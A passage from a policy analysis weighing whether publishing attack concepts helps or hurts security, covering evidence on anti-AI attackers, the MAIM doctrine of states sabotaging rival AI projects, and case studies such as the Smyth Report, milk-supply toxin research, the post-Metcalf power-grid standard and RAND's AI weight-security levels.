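In five of the six completed cases, the attackers needed only some mixture of ready-made tools, easily found targets and simple methods. Two of them involved published security work, which in both cases described a specific weakness or provided a working tool. A published attack concept may have mattered in the grid plots, but none of the six completed cases is known to have depended on one.

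This pattern fits the Goldilocks zone fairly well, since most recorded attackers either lacked the skill to use a sophisticated concept or were states that did not need help. It also suggests that releasing working tools deserves more scrutiny than publishing general ideas, at least where criminals are the likely readers.

The lack of evidence that published concepts influenced attackers is only weak evidence that they had no influence. Criminals and spies rarely reveal what they read, and extremists' statements explain their politics rather than their sources. Let r be the share of attacks in which a published concept mattered, and v the chance that its role would then become public. The chance of seeing no publicly known influence among n independent attacks is (1 − rv)ⁿ. If a concept mattered in 30 percent of attacks and its role became public one time in five, the chance of seeing no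 known influence in ten attacks would be 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 percent. Someone who initially thought this scenario and no influence equally likely should still give the scenario a 35 percent chance after seeing ten attacks with no known influence. If the role became public four times in five, the chance of seeing no known influence would be only about 6 percent, so the same ten attacks would be much stronger evidence against that level of influence.

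There are also too few cases to estimate rates with confidence. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) reviews the record of anti-AI violence and compares it with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. An earlier study McCabe co-wrote on left-wing terrorism in the United States drew criticism for relying on five incidents. LAist quotes the researcher Amy Cooter as saying that five was too few to infer a major increase. The same objection applies to any percentage calculated from the table above.

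Larger datasets don't reliably show what attackers had read. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots, but it relies on public reporting and monitoring of extremists, which would often miss this. Lubrano says there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases often list them under other causes.

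As with the software studies, the record is probably least complete for foreign intelligence services, which could make the most use of a published attack concept. Many detailed studies of AI infrastructure security date from 2024 or later, so there has been little time for a reader to plan an attack and for investigators to trace the idea to its source.

Evidence about amateurs may improve as more of them use AI models for research. Investigators said the suspects in the 2025 bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Unlike a seized report, a chat log can record what someone asked and learned. Veilleux-Lepage says it is still unclear whether AI chat programs gave attackers abilities they would otherwise have lacked.

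## Publishing frameworks for sabotage between states

Iran seems to have attacked data centres in the Gulf without needing a published plan. Since 2025, however, strategists have publicly argued that great powers should expect to sabotage each other's AI projects and should make this clear in advance. Their escalation frameworks differ from ordinary security research because a strategist who publishes a threat of sabotage needs the rival to keep believing it would work, while a researcher who reports a flaw hopes someone will fix it.

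### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known framework comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, might overpower all the others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would feel threatened either way, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. Each state knows that its rivals can do this, which should discourage all of them from trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

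Under MAD, each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a project it fears. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

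The escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes measures to keep the standoff stable. States would discuss which projects they could not tolerate and learn to distinguish them from data centres that merely serve consumers. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would improve their means of sabotage short of physical attack, and eventually allow AI-assisted inspections of each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a drastic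 escalation.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether it predicts or recommends sabotage. A commenter defending the paper under their essay concedes the point and replies that it does both. In the commenter's account, states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other, and they should try to keep things that way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the strategy, is more explicit, stating that "policymakers must put this strategy into action".

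### Why the threat has to be public

A security researcher can often warn an owner privately and lose nothing by it, but a state can't deter a rival with a threat that the rival hasn't heard of. Suppose a state values a successful AI project at V. It expects sabotage to stop the project with probability s, and expects to suffer a further loss C if that happens. If giving the project up is worth zero, the state does better to give up only when

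sC > (1 − s)V.

C has to be more than a quarter of V if s is 0.8, and more than V if s is 0.5. The relevant s is the rival's own estimate, so a highly effective but entirely secret means of sabotage doesn't affect the rival's decision.

*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore treats common knowledge as a condition of deterrence. Each side has to know about the threat, know that the other side knows, and so on. The escalation ladder also has to be common knowledge. A government that discovers someone has sabotaged its training run must guess whether this is a limited warning or the start of a war. It is more likely to guess correctly if both governments have already discussed what limited warnings look like. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival can learn from an early act of sabotage that it has crossed a line, but this is true only if the rival already has some idea where the lines are.

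None of this requires exact thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without defining "sufficiently", and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. A vague threat may be enough to deter an attack, though rivals could have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

It is less clear that the discussion has to be public. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and the two sides have published three reports on AI terminology. Talks like these could cover much of the escalation ladder without public articles. But MAIM's proponents want more than an understanding between governments. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* made the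 case to a general audience in TIME, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to need to justify sabotage at home as well as abroad, which would require the public to know about the doctrine.

### Keeping the means secret

A state can make its threat believable by showing what it can do, but this may ruin the capability. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a trade-off between the political advantage of revealing a secret capability and the military advantage of hiding it. Unlike a tank, a way into an enemy's computers may stop working as soon as the enemy learns of it.

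Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives an example from the 1960s, when the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the Soviets could have responded by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. If it had tried to deter the Soviets by announcing the ability, it would have lost it sooner.

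When a state is considering revealing a capability, Green and Long suggest asking if it could replace the capability and if the adversary could counter it. In 1983 the United States revealed intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist the expensive overhaul needed to defeat it. By contrast, the United States allegedly kept secret a programme to disrupt Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could probably fix the weakness fairly easily.

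Covert means of sabotaging an AI project probably belong with the second case, because a rival that learns of the weakness they exploit can fix it, and the attacker may not have another. Missiles are at the other extreme, since everyone knows that states have them and that they work. This is a problem for MAIM's ladder. A state could use the lower rungs at modest risk, but its ability to use them is the hardest to prove in advance. Its ability to use the top rung is easy to prove, but it would be very reluctant to do so. A rival might therefore believe only the threat that the state is least likely to carry out.

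States can partly get round this by revealing what a force can do while concealing the technical details. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked but apparently misled them about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, recommends this as a general approach. He adds that secrecy also harms military performance, because people who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions tend to use it badly.

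Some disclosures are meant to make a rival waste money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes states that reveal part of a capability to provoke rivals into spending on countermeasures based on an incomplete understanding. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a similar benefit from MAIM, because a rival that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked it, leaving less for research.

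So a state can publish its doctrine while keeping its methods secret. This is even easier for a think tank, which has no secret methods to lose. It can describe the ladder without technical details, and adding them would do little for deterrence, because the rival cares about what the opposing government can do.

### What a government could learn from it

MAIM probably gives the United States and China very little uplift. Both have agencies whose job is to find ways into rivals' systems, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that preparing to disrupt those systems is part of the agencies' mandate even when the stakes are low. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes many historical examples of states sabotaging rivals' military technology. In the earlier inequality, q is close to 1 for these readers.

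The Smyth Report is the main reason for caution. Henry Smyth (1945) wrote it for the general public, and it came out three days after the United States dropped its second atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, worried less about revealing the general picture, such as which ways of producing bomb material had worked, than about revealing technical details, because he thought people could too easily learn the general picture from newspapers. Some critics objected at the time that a newcomer most needed the general picture, because anyone who started with the right approach would discover the details. The physicist Leo Szilard, whom Boyd quotes, said the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel".

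Events supported the critics. The report saved Soviet designers work, and decades later an Iraqi weapons scientist, Khidhir Hamza, used the American bomb project's published reports in Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme. Boyd quotes Hamza as saying that American officials "would have kicked themselves" if they had known how valuable the reports would be.

The Soviets also read the Smyth Report closely. Between the first printing and the Princeton University Press edition a few weeks later, someone removed a sentence about an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the American reactors. In 1948 the physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with the American texts and found that it mostly followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence. The deletion came too late to keep the information secret, and it may have shown the Soviets which sentence the Americans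 regretted publishing.

So an overview can help even a very capable state. But the Smyth Report described a project that had succeeded, and Soviet planners learned from it which of several expensive approaches would work. They could not have confirmed this by reasoning alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* can't identify which sabotage methods have worked, because no state is publicly known to have stopped a rival's leading AI project that way. A later publication that identified a successful method, even in general terms, would be much closer to the Smyth Report and would deserve a much stricter review.

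A government that hasn't thought much about AI might learn more from a published framework. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work. A reader in such a government, or a smaller one, could get the idea that disabling someone else's project is a substitute for having one. That would be an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, though governments with serious intelligence services have presumably had the idea already.

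### Objections to the strategy

Most criticism of MAIM is about the strategy itself and would apply even if the proposal had never been published. The most fully developed objection is that states can't see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, notes that chips and data centres are easiest to watch but may be poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies had spent on their models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress could also come in bursts that end before a rival notices, or be spread over many laboratories. Another problem is that spying to monitor a project looks the same as spying to steal it.

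False alarms are a particular problem when bids for dominance are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2 percent chance of making a bid in any year. An intelligence service detects a real bid 90 percent of the time, and in years without one it wrongly reports a bid 5 percent of the time. In 1,000 years it would raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A state that sabotaged its rival at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was making no bid, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late. Arnold adds that each side knows the other faces this choice, which gives both a reason to strike early.

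Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed thresholds would reduce it. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check. This is a fair answer if states would be inclined to attack even without the doctrine, but otherwise the doctrine adds a danger.

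In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that states would sabotage each other's AI projects, and writes that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking this way at present. Most reports on official Chinese perceptions agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and don't expect a sudden moment of strategic defeat. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would justify a war. History offers some support for the view that states hesitate. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons although several stronger countries badly wanted to prevent it, and none was willing to start a war to do so.

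Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that made MAD work, including a clear line, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation, and find that MAIM has none of them in the same form. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test, because MAIM depends on disrupting a project rather than retaliating after an attack. They thereby answer some of the seven differences, but not the related concern that the state whose project is sabotaged might retaliate. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese leader might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

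Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. In the inequality above, this means that C is close to zero and the threat never deters. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful without stopping the race, because the rival may switch to less alarming methods. That seems plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" suggests.

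The critics don't agree on an alternative. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they back the promise with intelligence and resilience. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is each side's rational choice. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) rejects the comparison with arms control, on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology and inspectors can't count it like missiles. It also describes China as behind in several critical areas, so that slowing everyone else down would benefit Beijing. If the paper is right, the inspections in MAIM's more stable forms would be very hard to arrange.

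### Objections to publishing it

Publication allowed the critics to find these faults. Wildeford and Delaney, who think MAIM probably won't work, still think it was valuable to work through the problem in public while things were relatively quiet. A secret doctrine with the same observability problem would be more dangerous, because nobody outside the government could point it out. But publishing such a framework has its own hazards, even if nobody learns a method from it.

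One hazard is that sabotage comes to seem normal. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people now regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. MAIM depends on changing this, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that norms should become more accepting of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects. Normalising sabotage, which a critic would call a hazard, is therefore partly the purpose of the publication. Whether it is harmful depends on whether sabotage would prevent something worse, so this objection to publishing can't be fully separated from the objection to the strategy. But even a supporter should worry that the norm could loosen more than intended. A government used to the idea of disabling superintelligence projects may find it easier to attack an ordinary data centre that it dislikes for other reasons.

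The idea has spread through the policy literature. Two months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* said that a world of mutual sabotage threats "may be a default" and gave its own escalation ladder. This shows influence on researchers, but there is no comparable evidence that a government has changed its plans.

A rival may also mistake a discussion of sabotage for a decision to carry it out. Something similar happened in the press in September 2026. CNAS (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined how power might shift if the United States or China built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas. It argued that AGI would not automatically bring dominance and that a state would still have to turn it into wealth and influence. Sabotage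 by whichever state was behind was one of many topics it discussed. According to Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026), a Malaysian commentary, Stokes said at an event on 3 September that the American government should consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and physical measures.

The next day, Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summed up the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". A week later, WinFuture's German technology report *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) ran under a headline that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. An incident monitor on the OECD's website classed the proposal itself as a hazard in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), although an AI system wrote the summary and it isn't an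 official OECD view. The original report had questioned whether AGI would bring dominance, but within about two weeks it was known abroad as a call for air strikes.

Chinese intelligence analysts can read the original, so a headline is unlikely to mislead them, but they might still draw the wrong conclusion from the text itself. Because Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration, a reader in Beijing could take his report for an early sign of official policy. The risk is greater with the MAIM paper, which is meant to make China believe the threat. The paper helps to deter Chinese leaders if it persuades them that an attack is possible, but it may give them a reason to strike first if they conclude that one is already planned. An author in Washington has little control over which of these happens.

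There is little evidence of how China reads these publications, and most of the published debate about MAIM is by Americans. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for slowing work on superintelligence, under the heading "Better slow than sorry". That piece and the Tsinghua centre's account of its talks with Brookings suggest that some Chinese experts would be willing to discuss limits. Neither is a reply to MAIM or indicates how those experts would react to a threat.

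A public threat can also lead the other side to protect itself, which would be a good result for most publications. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want it resilient enough that no rival would gain from attacking it. Such protection is a serious problem for MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Publishing an escalation ladder could therefore make its milder options, such as cyberattack, ineffective. Data centre owners would still be better protected against other attackers, including criminals.

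The last group of readers is extremists, for whom *Superintelligence Strategy* was never intended. The paper mentions the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's AI project. It means ease for a major power, but al-Zawahiri's message shows how a reader can pick up official remarks that something is easy and ignore the conditions. Extremists already have the idea of attacking data centres, so the paper would probably be more useful to them as a justification than as a source of ideas. It comes from well-known figures in technology, and it presents destroying an AI project as self-defence against a threat to everyone's survival.

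No public account links an attack to MAIM, but the American government has been more careful in a similar situation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an institute funded by the US Army asked Hollywood screenwriters and directors to invent terrorist plots, and the results stayed secret. Boyd quotes an official's explanation: "Our worst nightmare was that we would suggest scenarios to terrorists." Those plots had no deterrent value, so the government lost nothing by keeping them secret. A deterrence framework can't keep its threat secret, but it can leave out the scenarios and state in its summary, where journalists will see it, that the argument applies only to governments.

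## Whether published warnings changed spending on defence

Press coverage, a hearing or a paragraph in an annual report can show that an attack concept drew attention, but not that owners improved their defences. People who publish attack concepts usually expect that improvement, and they often cite such attention as evidence of it. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* quotes the 2016 annual report in which Xcel Energy, an American utility, told investors that terrorists might target its plants and power lines. A company can make that statement without spending more on security.

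New rules are better evidence, because a regulator can penalise owners who ignore them, although some owners will comply only on paper. Spending is better still, but a company can waste the money or count guards it would have hired anyway. The best evidence would show that security improved, so that a competent red team or a real attacker now fails where it would once have succeeded. Few owners publish that evidence, and they have good reason not to, since attackers would want to read it.

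Even perfect spending figures would not show whether a warning caused a change in spending on defence. The warning's effect is the difference between what owners spend after it and what they would have spent without it, and nobody observes the second amount. A before-and-after comparison uses the previous year's spending in its place, which works badly in an industry that is growing fast. By IAPS's figures, American data centre companies' spending on physical assets rose 40 percent in two years. Security spending could have risen as much by remaining the same share of that spending, even if no warning had any effect.

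A comparison group would help in estimating a warning's effect on spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending per building rises from $10 million to $16 million among owners who received a warning, and from $10 million to $14 million among similar owners who didn't. The estimated effect is $2 million per building, not $6 million. But a published warning can reach every owner, so there may be no unwarned group.

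Attacks make it harder to tell whether a published warning changed spending. Within a few months, an attack can frighten owners into spending, give journalists a reason to write about the weakness and give legislators a reason to act. Spending would then rise after publication even if no owner had read what was published. A new law is harder to interpret, because the warning may have helped to bring it about. The warning deserves some credit for the spending that the law forced, but only if the law wasn't coming anyway. Nobody can settle that without knowing what persuaded the legislators, though the order of events rules out some answers.

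### The milk supply

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu published a study of what would happen if a terrorist put a toxin into the American milk supply. Rigoglioso (2005), writing for Stanford's business school, reported their estimate that about 400,000 people could drink contaminated milk, and Wein's view that prevention would add about one cent to the price of a half-gallon. Officials tried to stop the paper. Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* quotes a letter in which Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, called it a "road map for terrorists". The National Academy of Sciences' journal held the paper for a few weeks and then printed it unchanged.

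By then the industry had been working on the problem for about three years. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association writes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised the threat with dairy companies in 2002. David Acheson of the FDA describes a restricted 2004 government report that showed the industry where the milk supply was vulnerable. He says producers improved their security in response to it and to continuing talks with the agency.

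The most important change was probably to pasteurisation, since enough heat destroys the toxin. In a 2005 rejoinder to Wein on the Federation of American Scientists website, Milton Leitenberg and George Smith cited an internal document indicating that processors had quietly raised pasteurisation times and temperatures about 12 months earlier, around mid-2004. Wein briefed federal health and homeland security officials in September 2004, so if the document is right, the main fix came before even his private warning.

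Some later food-safety research nevertheless describes the hotter pasteurisation as a response to the 2005 study. This mistake is easy to make because the study is public and most of the earlier warnings aren't. Similarly, a think tank's report on AI infrastructure could easily get the credit for a change that followed a confidential briefing.

Shapiro and Siegel, by contrast, argue that the department's objection makes sense only if officials knew that the industry hadn't fixed the weaknesses. They take this as support for the idea that publicity makes owners bear more of the social cost of an attack. Their argument has some merit. In an editorial printed with the paper, the academy's president wrote that the government was still trying to reach 100 percent compliance with the safer processes, so some processors evidently hadn't changed. Publication may have led them to change, but there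 is no public count of how many processors complied before and after it. Officials may also object to a paper because they fear blame, whatever the industry has done, as Shapiro and Siegel's own survey suggests.

Wein had also wanted the FDA to make its voluntary guidelines mandatory, including locks on milk tanks and trucks, and to require a rapid toxin test for every truck. Acheson wrote after the study came out that the agency still had no authority to regulate food defence, and that the government was paying someone to develop a rapid test. In July 2005, the month the paper appeared in print, four federal agencies launched a joint programme with companies and states to assess weaknesses in the food supply. But four agencies can't design such a programme in a few weeks, so the paper probably had little to do with it.

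It is also unclear whether the hotter pasteurisation made people safer overall. Food scientists later estimated that treating all American milk this way could raise annual deaths from listeriosis, a bacterial infection, from 18 to 670, because bacteria that enter the milk after pasteurisation grow better in it. Judging the defence only by the processors' spending would leave out this risk.

### Audits of nuclear plants and radioactive materials

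In 2003, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published audits of two Nuclear Regulatory Commission security programmes, with very different results.

Shapiro and Siegel say that GAO's series of audits on commercial nuclear power plants "played a key role in overcoming industry resistance" to stricter standards. They give this only one sentence, though, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a strong alternative explanation. The commission ordered plants to tighten security in February 2002 and revised its description of the attackers they must defeat in April 2003. GAO published the first audit some months later, so the audits can't have started the process. They may well have helped the commission hold its position once the industry began to complain about cost, although it still gave way on some of the attackers' weapons.

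The other audit, published in 2003, found weaknesses in how the commission licensed buyers of radioactive material. Boyd reports that undercover investigators got past the licensing checks in 2007, so the commission had left the weaknesses open for four years. It suspended its licensing programme only after that. In terms of the earlier inequality, the audit may have raised u, the chance that publication gives an attacker usable knowledge, while f₁, the chance of a timely fix, hardly changed.

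Power plants are few and conspicuous, and people were already worried about them, whereas hardly anyone outside the field would have been thinking about licences for industrial equipment. That may be the whole explanation. A successful test in 2007 may also have persuaded people whom a written description in 2003 had not. If so, authors face an awkward choice, because a working demonstration is also more useful to an attacker. Two cases can't decide between these explanations, and they don't add up to a success rate, since Boyd was arguing for restraint and Shapiro and Siegel for openness.

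### The power grid after Metcalf

The American power grid is the best-documented case of a physical weakness that is slow to fix, and it resembles the lowest layer of AI infrastructure. Most of the dates below come from the study of the grid standard already mentioned and from the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC, the non-profit corporation that writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid.

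| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warns publicly that the loss of a few large substations could black out a region |
| From about 2000 | Utilities invest in voluntary security measures |
| April 2013 | An unknown attacker with a rifle disables the Metcalf substation in California |
| Later in 2013 | FERC analyses which substations matter most |
| February 2014 | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes a detailed account of the attack |
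| 7 March 2014 | FERC orders NERC to write a mandatory physical security standard |
| 12 March 2014 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the findings of FERC's unpublished analysis |
| 23 May 2014 | NERC submits the standard |
| 20 November 2014 | FERC approves it |
| October 2015 to November 2016 | The requirements take effect in stages |

The leaked analysis can't have prompted the order, which came five days before the newspaper printed it. It probably didn't speed up the standard much either, since FERC had already given NERC 90 days to write one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Department of Energy officials later concluded that the analysis rested on "highly unlikely assumptions", and that losing the substations would not have had the consequences it described. Defenders therefore seem to have gained very little from the leak, and extremists have repeated the analysis's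 conclusion ever since.

The February article is a more plausible cause. FERC issued its order almost eleven months after the attack but only about a month after the article, and within days of the article four senators had asked FERC and NERC whether the grid needed minimum security standards. But FERC's own analysis dates from 2013, so it was worried before the public was. Most likely, the attack convinced FERC to act and the article made it hard to wait any longer, though we don't know how long it would have waited otherwise.

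The article described an attack that had already happened. The closest thing to a published attack concept was the 1990 warning, which led to no mandatory rule in the next 23 years. When FERC issued its order, it noted that the existing standards did not specifically require owners to protect against physical attack. The warning may still have done some good. Utilities improved their voluntary practices, and the new standard's first requirement, that owners identify their critical substations, follows the reasoning of the 1990 report. A warning might therefore shape the response to an attack years later, even if it could not have prompted that response by itself.

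FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved six requirements for owners of the most important substations. An owner must identify any substation whose loss could make the wider grid unstable, and have an independent party check the result. If another company operates the substation, the owner must tell it. Whoever is responsible then assesses the threats, writes and carries out a security plan, and has a third party review both the assessment and the plan. The owner chooses the walls, cameras and guards, so the standard doesn't set how much anyone must spend.

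The cost of the physical protection that FERC wanted owners to buy is hard to establish. FERC had to justify the paperwork burden to the White House budget office, but a paperwork estimate covers assessments and records, not the protection itself. The Congressional Research Service lists capital investment among the changes in the industry by 2018. It says these changes may be significant and widespread, but public information about them is limited, so any total for the industry would be largely guesswork.

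There is more evidence on compliance. By February 2018 NERC had audited about 45 percent of the owners with critical substations and found 19 lesser problems but no major failures. It had rated eight of the problems as minimal or moderate risk, including two that warranted a fine, and was still reviewing the rest. The detailed findings are confidential. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the grid was probably more secure than five years earlier, though not necessarily as secure as it should be according to the industry's own risk assessments.

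An audit of this kind checks whether an owner has followed the standard, not whether an attack would fail. Real attacks haven't shown whether the standard works either. An attack on a Utah substation in September 2016 cut power to 13,000 customers for up to eight hours, but the standard's last requirements had not yet taken effect. The substations in the Baltimore plot appear to fall under the standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security*, but police stopped that plot before anyone tested their defences. FERC was unsure enough to order a study of whether the standard worked, and NERC's *Robb Presents Physical Security Report to FERC* announced in 2023 that the study had set out ways to strengthen it.

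The standard applies only to substations above a certain size, so researchers could learn more from it by comparing spending at substations just above that size with spending at those just below it. They would need confidential data, and they would be measuring the effect of the standard rather than of any publication.

Data centre owners may also respond to warnings less readily than utilities did. A utility can often ask its regulator to let it recover security costs through electricity prices. A data centre operator competing for tenants has to absorb those costs or risk losing business, so it has less reason to act on a warning voluntarily.

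### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues), has had the most visible influence of any AI security publication. According to Irregular, the aim was to help AI companies plan their security and to help policymakers discuss it with them. It has plainly achieved the second aim, because companies, officials and critics now use its five security levels as a common scale. Level 1 is designed to stop amateurs, level 3 to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 to stop a state's best hackers when the company is their top priority.

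Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale directly. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies' safety plans, the framework recommends security roughly equal to level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how capable a model is. Level 4 applies once a model can do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch objects that the company repeatedly calls these recommendations rather than commitments, and gives outsiders no way to check them. Anthropic wrote its own standard instead, and says it has implemented it. It published the first version of the underlying policy in September 2023, so at least one large developer was already making public promises about security the year before RAND's final report, though RAND also published an interim version in 2023.

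Official documents have been slower to address the subject. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, and standards for them. Almost a year later, the American Security Project reported that those standards did not yet exist. Work on standards has gone further, through the draft requirements for level 5 and NIST's July 2026 workshop. RAND calls its extension of the levels to know-how "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

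The evidence so far consists of citations, and none of these documents obliges a company to buy anything. The evidence about what companies have built consists of informed guesses. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers are finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, and adds that nobody states this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. Both estimates could be right, but neither comes with an audit, and they are too close together to show a trend.

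The companies may have moved from level 2 to level 3 since 2024, but they would have wanted better protection even if RAND had never published. Over that period their models became much more valuable to steal and, once models could find and exploit software flaws, much more dangerous in a thief's hands. The companies' own policies may also have pushed them to improve security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. A company that expects to keep such a promise has a large financial reason to improve its security before those conditions are met.

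RAND's report probably made it easier to ask companies for stronger security. A customer or critic can now say that level 3 isn't enough and ask when a company will reach level 4, without describing any particular weakness. This benefit is modest, but the report carries much less risk than a published list of failures at named companies would. There is no published estimate of how much any company spent because of the report.

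### Gladstone AI and IAPS

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government on AI risk, published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. The report warned that American AI data centres were badly exposed to espionage and sabotage. Three months later, the AI Action Plan called for high-security data centres, so the report could have influenced the plan. But thousands of people and organisations sent the White House advice on the plan, and RAND had been calling for stronger security since 2024. Any influence Gladstone had was on a passage in the plan, and the plan's standards still hadn't appeared in June 2026.

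Three of IAPS's four proposals can be roughly checked against events up to mid-2026. One was for NIST to develop a security standard for AI data centres, and NIST is now working on the subject. This is the most promising of the three, but the Action Plan had already asked for something similar, so NIST had reason to start without IAPS's proposal.

The other two have gone less well. IAPS wanted AI companies and governments to share information about breaches and near misses. The American Security Project reports that the law protecting American companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025 and was temporarily extended only to September 2026. IAPS also wanted Western governments to move the supply of important data centre components out of China. American companies still regularly buy circuit boards and optical parts there, and have more recently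 started buying liquid cooling equipment there too.

None of this proves that officials ignored IAPS, because supply chains take years to move and a warning may be delaying a decline without producing an improvement. But the proposal that has advanced furthest has so far required only drafting.

### How much anyone is spending

No published study estimates the effect of a warning on security spending in AI. The closest evidence is the software research described earlier, which found that vendors patch sooner after disclosure. But patching takes a few weeks of programmers' time, a much smaller commitment than rebuilding a cooling system.

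AI developers rarely say what they spend on security, so even total spending is hard to determine. The American Security Project calls for at least $2 billion more than currently projected for cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside $500 billion more for computing. These are estimates of what the country needs, not records of money spent or promised.

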